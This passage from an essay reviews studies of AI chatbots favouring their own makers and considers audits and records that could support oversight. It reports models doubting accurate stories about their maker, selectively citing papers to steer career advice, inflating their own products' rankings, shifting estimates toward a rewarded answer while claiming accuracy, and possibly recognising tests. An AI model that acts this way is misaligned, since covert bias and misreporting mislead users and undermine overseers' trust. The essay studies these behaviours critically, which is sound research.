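There was strong evidence of favour for the first four companies and none for the other three. The AI graders showed no detectable favour towards their own makers. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the effect is too small to notice in a single conversation but could matter when millions of people ask about the same scandal.

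Such favour can also damage the reputation of whoever reported the story. Four of the prompts asked whether the author was trustworthy, fair or biased. About 22% of the replies Anthropic's models gave about Anthropic included doubts about whether the story was genuine, compared with 9% of their replies about other companies. A reader who believed those doubts would trust an outlet less because of a story it had reported correctly. Some of the stories broke after the models' training ended, which was a reason for doubt, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates of favour.

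Because the researchers supplied each story, the test measured how models discuss a report that a user already has, not whether an answer engine would find the report or leave it out.

### Choosing the evidence

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on career advice. Users described an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, then asked only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. The companies' names should have made no difference to which papers were relevant or what they found.

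Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited the paper "Crafting a Job" in 50% of its replies when the user had a job offer from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper argues that employees can reshape dull work, which makes the duller offer look better. Claude's summaries of the paper also favoured leaving more strongly when the offer came from Anthropic. Every citation could be genuine and every summary defensible, so someone who read a single reply would have no reason to object. Researchers found the bias only by comparing many replies.

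Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of replies about an offer from Anthropic. That warning is useful, but readers can't learn from it which papers a neutral answer would have included. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this task, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues caution against ranking companies by these results because they developed most of their tests on Claude, which made them more likely to find its faults.

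In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 places higher than benchmark scores justified, and OpenAI's models did this most strongly.

In *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?*, Hetzscholdt (2026) published ChatGPT-6.2's review of the evidence. According to the review, Michael Conklin found no systematic self-interest in 26 measurements of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, but OpenAI's models promoted themselves most clearly in Dubash and Friedler's study. ChatGPT can therefore report evidence against its maker, though one essay can't show how often it does.

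### Why the public product may differ from the tested model

Researchers usually test models through an API rather than the public website, which may hide some of the models' favouritism towards themselves. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to pair the names of rival systems with pleasant and unpleasant words. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o's pairings favoured its own name over Claude's in 90% of cases. Through the API, they did so in 51% of cases, about what chance would produce.

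The researchers suspected that the API version of the model lacked information about its identity, which the website's system prompt supplies. When they told the API version that it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to 91%. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini over GPT almost every time. The preference extended to the companies behind the names. Pairing words is very different from summarising the news, but the researchers also found favouritism when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for security software.

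*Relative Bias* (2025) found a similar gap at Meta. On ten sensitive questions about the company, its Meta AI chatbot answered differently from other companies' models, while the freely available version of Llama 4, the model behind the chatbot, did not. The measure shows only that the chatbot's answers were unusual, and they may have been evasive rather than flattering. Still, the gap suggests that something Meta added to the product changed them. Finke and Casper's null results for Meta and Google therefore don't rule out bias in the Meta AI chatbot or AI Overviews, which they did not test.

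These experiments also show how a chatbot could come to favour its maker without anyone planning it. A company may tell its chatbot what it is only so that it can answer the question "Who are you?" Finke and Casper suggest that models might also learn to favour their maker from training text written by its employees, or develop a goal of protecting its reputation. They don't rule out intention, and they cite a passage from the document setting out Anthropic's aims for Claude, in which Anthropic asks Claude to be cautious about harming the company's reputation. But that passage concerns harm caused by Claude's own actions, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic wants Claude to play down bad news.

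At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest and most capable model showed the least. Companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one reply that the user might be testing whether it would accept fabricated documents about Anthropic.

### When answers leave out who said what

An impartial answer can weaken oversight if it leaves out who turned out to be right. Suppose an AI company says before a release that its model can't help anyone attack a power grid, and an outside laboratory says it can. A year later, an attack proves the laboratory right. A chatbot then tells a legislator that "experts disagreed about the model's risks before its release". This is true, but it doesn't help the legislator decide whose next assessment to trust. A similarly vague answer would hide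 the record of a critic who had repeatedly predicted disasters that didn't happen.

Knowing who made a claim should be unusually useful when the subject is advanced AI, because a few companies make most of the important claims, and they make them repeatedly under the same names. A legislator could realistically remember which of five companies had kept its promises.

None of the tests above measured how often answers about AI companies identify who made a claim. In Bridgman and Owen's audit, answers about Canadian news usually left out the name of the original outlet when the question didn't ask for sources. If answers about AI are similar, missing attribution could affect more conversations than favouritism does, including those with models that show no favouritism. Researchers could test this by asking models about disputes that events have since settled, and counting how many answers name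 both the party that was right and the one that was wrong.

### Whether an AI system can have a track record

People could worry less about what a chatbot leaves out if they knew how reliable it had been on similar questions. But its record is harder to track than a newspaper's, because its answers vary between users and nobody can cite an old answer unless someone saved it.

An answer engine may also have changed by the time anyone knows whether its answer was right. If a company replaces its model every three months and a claim about AI safety takes a year to settle, the engine's track record on such claims will only cover retired models. Readers can still judge the company, as they judge a newspaper whose reporters come and go, but only if someone measures its successive models in the same way.

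Asking an answer engine the same set of questions every month would reveal shifts that no single answer could show. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites analyses that used a fixed set of questions and found that Grok's answers had moved to the right by 2025.

The panel of questions has to be large. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions about AI companies correctly, and an update lowers this to 85%. With 100 fresh questions in each round, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more over a quarter of the time. With 1,000, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. A panel that repeats the same questions can be smaller, because a hard question tends to be hard in both rounds, but a company can train its model on questions it has seen. A good panel would therefore keep some questions secret. Asking each question several times with a different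 company's name in it, as Betley and colleagues did, could detect favouritism as well as errors.

### Records that would help

Panels show how a system behaves on chosen questions. Other records would help people investigate the answers that the public actually received.

| Record | What outsiders could do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Archived answers | Prove what a system said on a given day | People's questions can reveal private matters |
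| Version identifiers | Link an error to a particular model | The system prompt or search index can change while the model stays the same |
| Researcher access | Study real questions and the pages a system retrieved | The company may choose who gets in |
| Published error logs | See which mistakes recur and whether the company fixes them | The company decides what counts as an error |

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems carry unforgeable credentials showing who developed them, which model version they run on and what data mainly trained them. When one system queries another, both would keep a standardized, tamper-proof log of the exchange, including the sources used and the weight given to each. A public log would list significant model updates and retractions of false outputs.

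They also want answers that people can prove wrong. A system would state what evidence it relied on, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would change its conclusion. In the power-grid example, it would have to state whether it accepted the company's claims or the laboratory's, and why.

The authors work at Google, which would have to follow such rules, and they discuss the drawbacks openly. Detailed records of who produced what could help governments spy on people. Readers may also ignore a long explanation, or trust an answer more just because it has one. A system's account of its own reasoning may also be false. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and told them that a good cause would receive money if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models shifted their estimates towards that side while claiming to be accurate.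 Outsiders therefore need to run their own comparisons as well as read the explanation.

At the end of 2026, laws in the EU and Britain require some disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines, including Google Search, to study risks to society. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators. In Britain, the CMA's rules require Google to tell publishers how people engage with their content in AI features. None of the three requires a company to publish an archive of its answers or a log of their errors.

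Companies have also made promises about how their models behave. OpenAI's published rules forbid steering users by selectively emphasizing or leaving out viewpoints, and Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests. Finke and Casper recommend that both companies say explicitly that their models should be impartial about their makers, and that developers train models to disclose the conflict of interest. Outsiders can use such promises as a standard, but someone still has to test whether the models meet it.

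### How chatbots could strengthen oversight

Chatbots may nevertheless help overseers more than they mislead them. AI companies' safety reports can run to hundreds of pages, and few legislators will read one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make it easier to understand what government agencies do, helping courts, Congress and the public oversee them more closely. The same reasoning applies to companies. A legislator who would otherwise read nothing may be better off with a summary that slightly flatters the company, especially if it leads to a pointed question at a hearing.

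Chatbots could also compare what companies say with what they do. Researchers at George Washington University did this by hand for OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, reading their websites and technical documents and questioning their chatbots. According to the university's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality*, only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or anything similar on their websites. A chatbot could repeat this comparison every month and list each promise a company had dropped or reworded.

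Finke and Casper advise journalists to use systems from more than one company, or none, on politically sensitive topics. Using a rival's chatbot is a simple precaution, but it would not correct a bias that all the companies share. The review Hetzscholdt published describes a study in which models recommended AI in career, education and investment advice to users who had never mentioned it. Users who compare rival chatbots could get different answers about which company is careless and still read in all of them that the industry needs little regulation.

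The claim that chatbots can aid oversight rests so far on argument, but an experiment could test it. Researchers could give legislative staff an AI company's long safety report with known weaknesses, along with the company's earlier promises. Some staff would work alone, some with the company's own chatbot and some with a rival's. The researchers would count how many weaknesses and broken promises each group found, and a month later ask the staff which company had made which claim.

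*Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates chatbots as sources of political information, measures whether answers represent the supplied information accurately, avoid steering the reader, and express no more certainty than the evidence allows. It also warns that a good average score can hide worse treatment of some parties, so researchers should score answers about a chatbot's maker separately from answers about the maker's rivals.

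If staff using the company's own chatbot found more of the faults than staff working alone, the chatbot would have strengthened oversight despite any bias. If they found fewer than staff using a rival's chatbot, the difference would be the number of faults they missed because of the conflict of interest.
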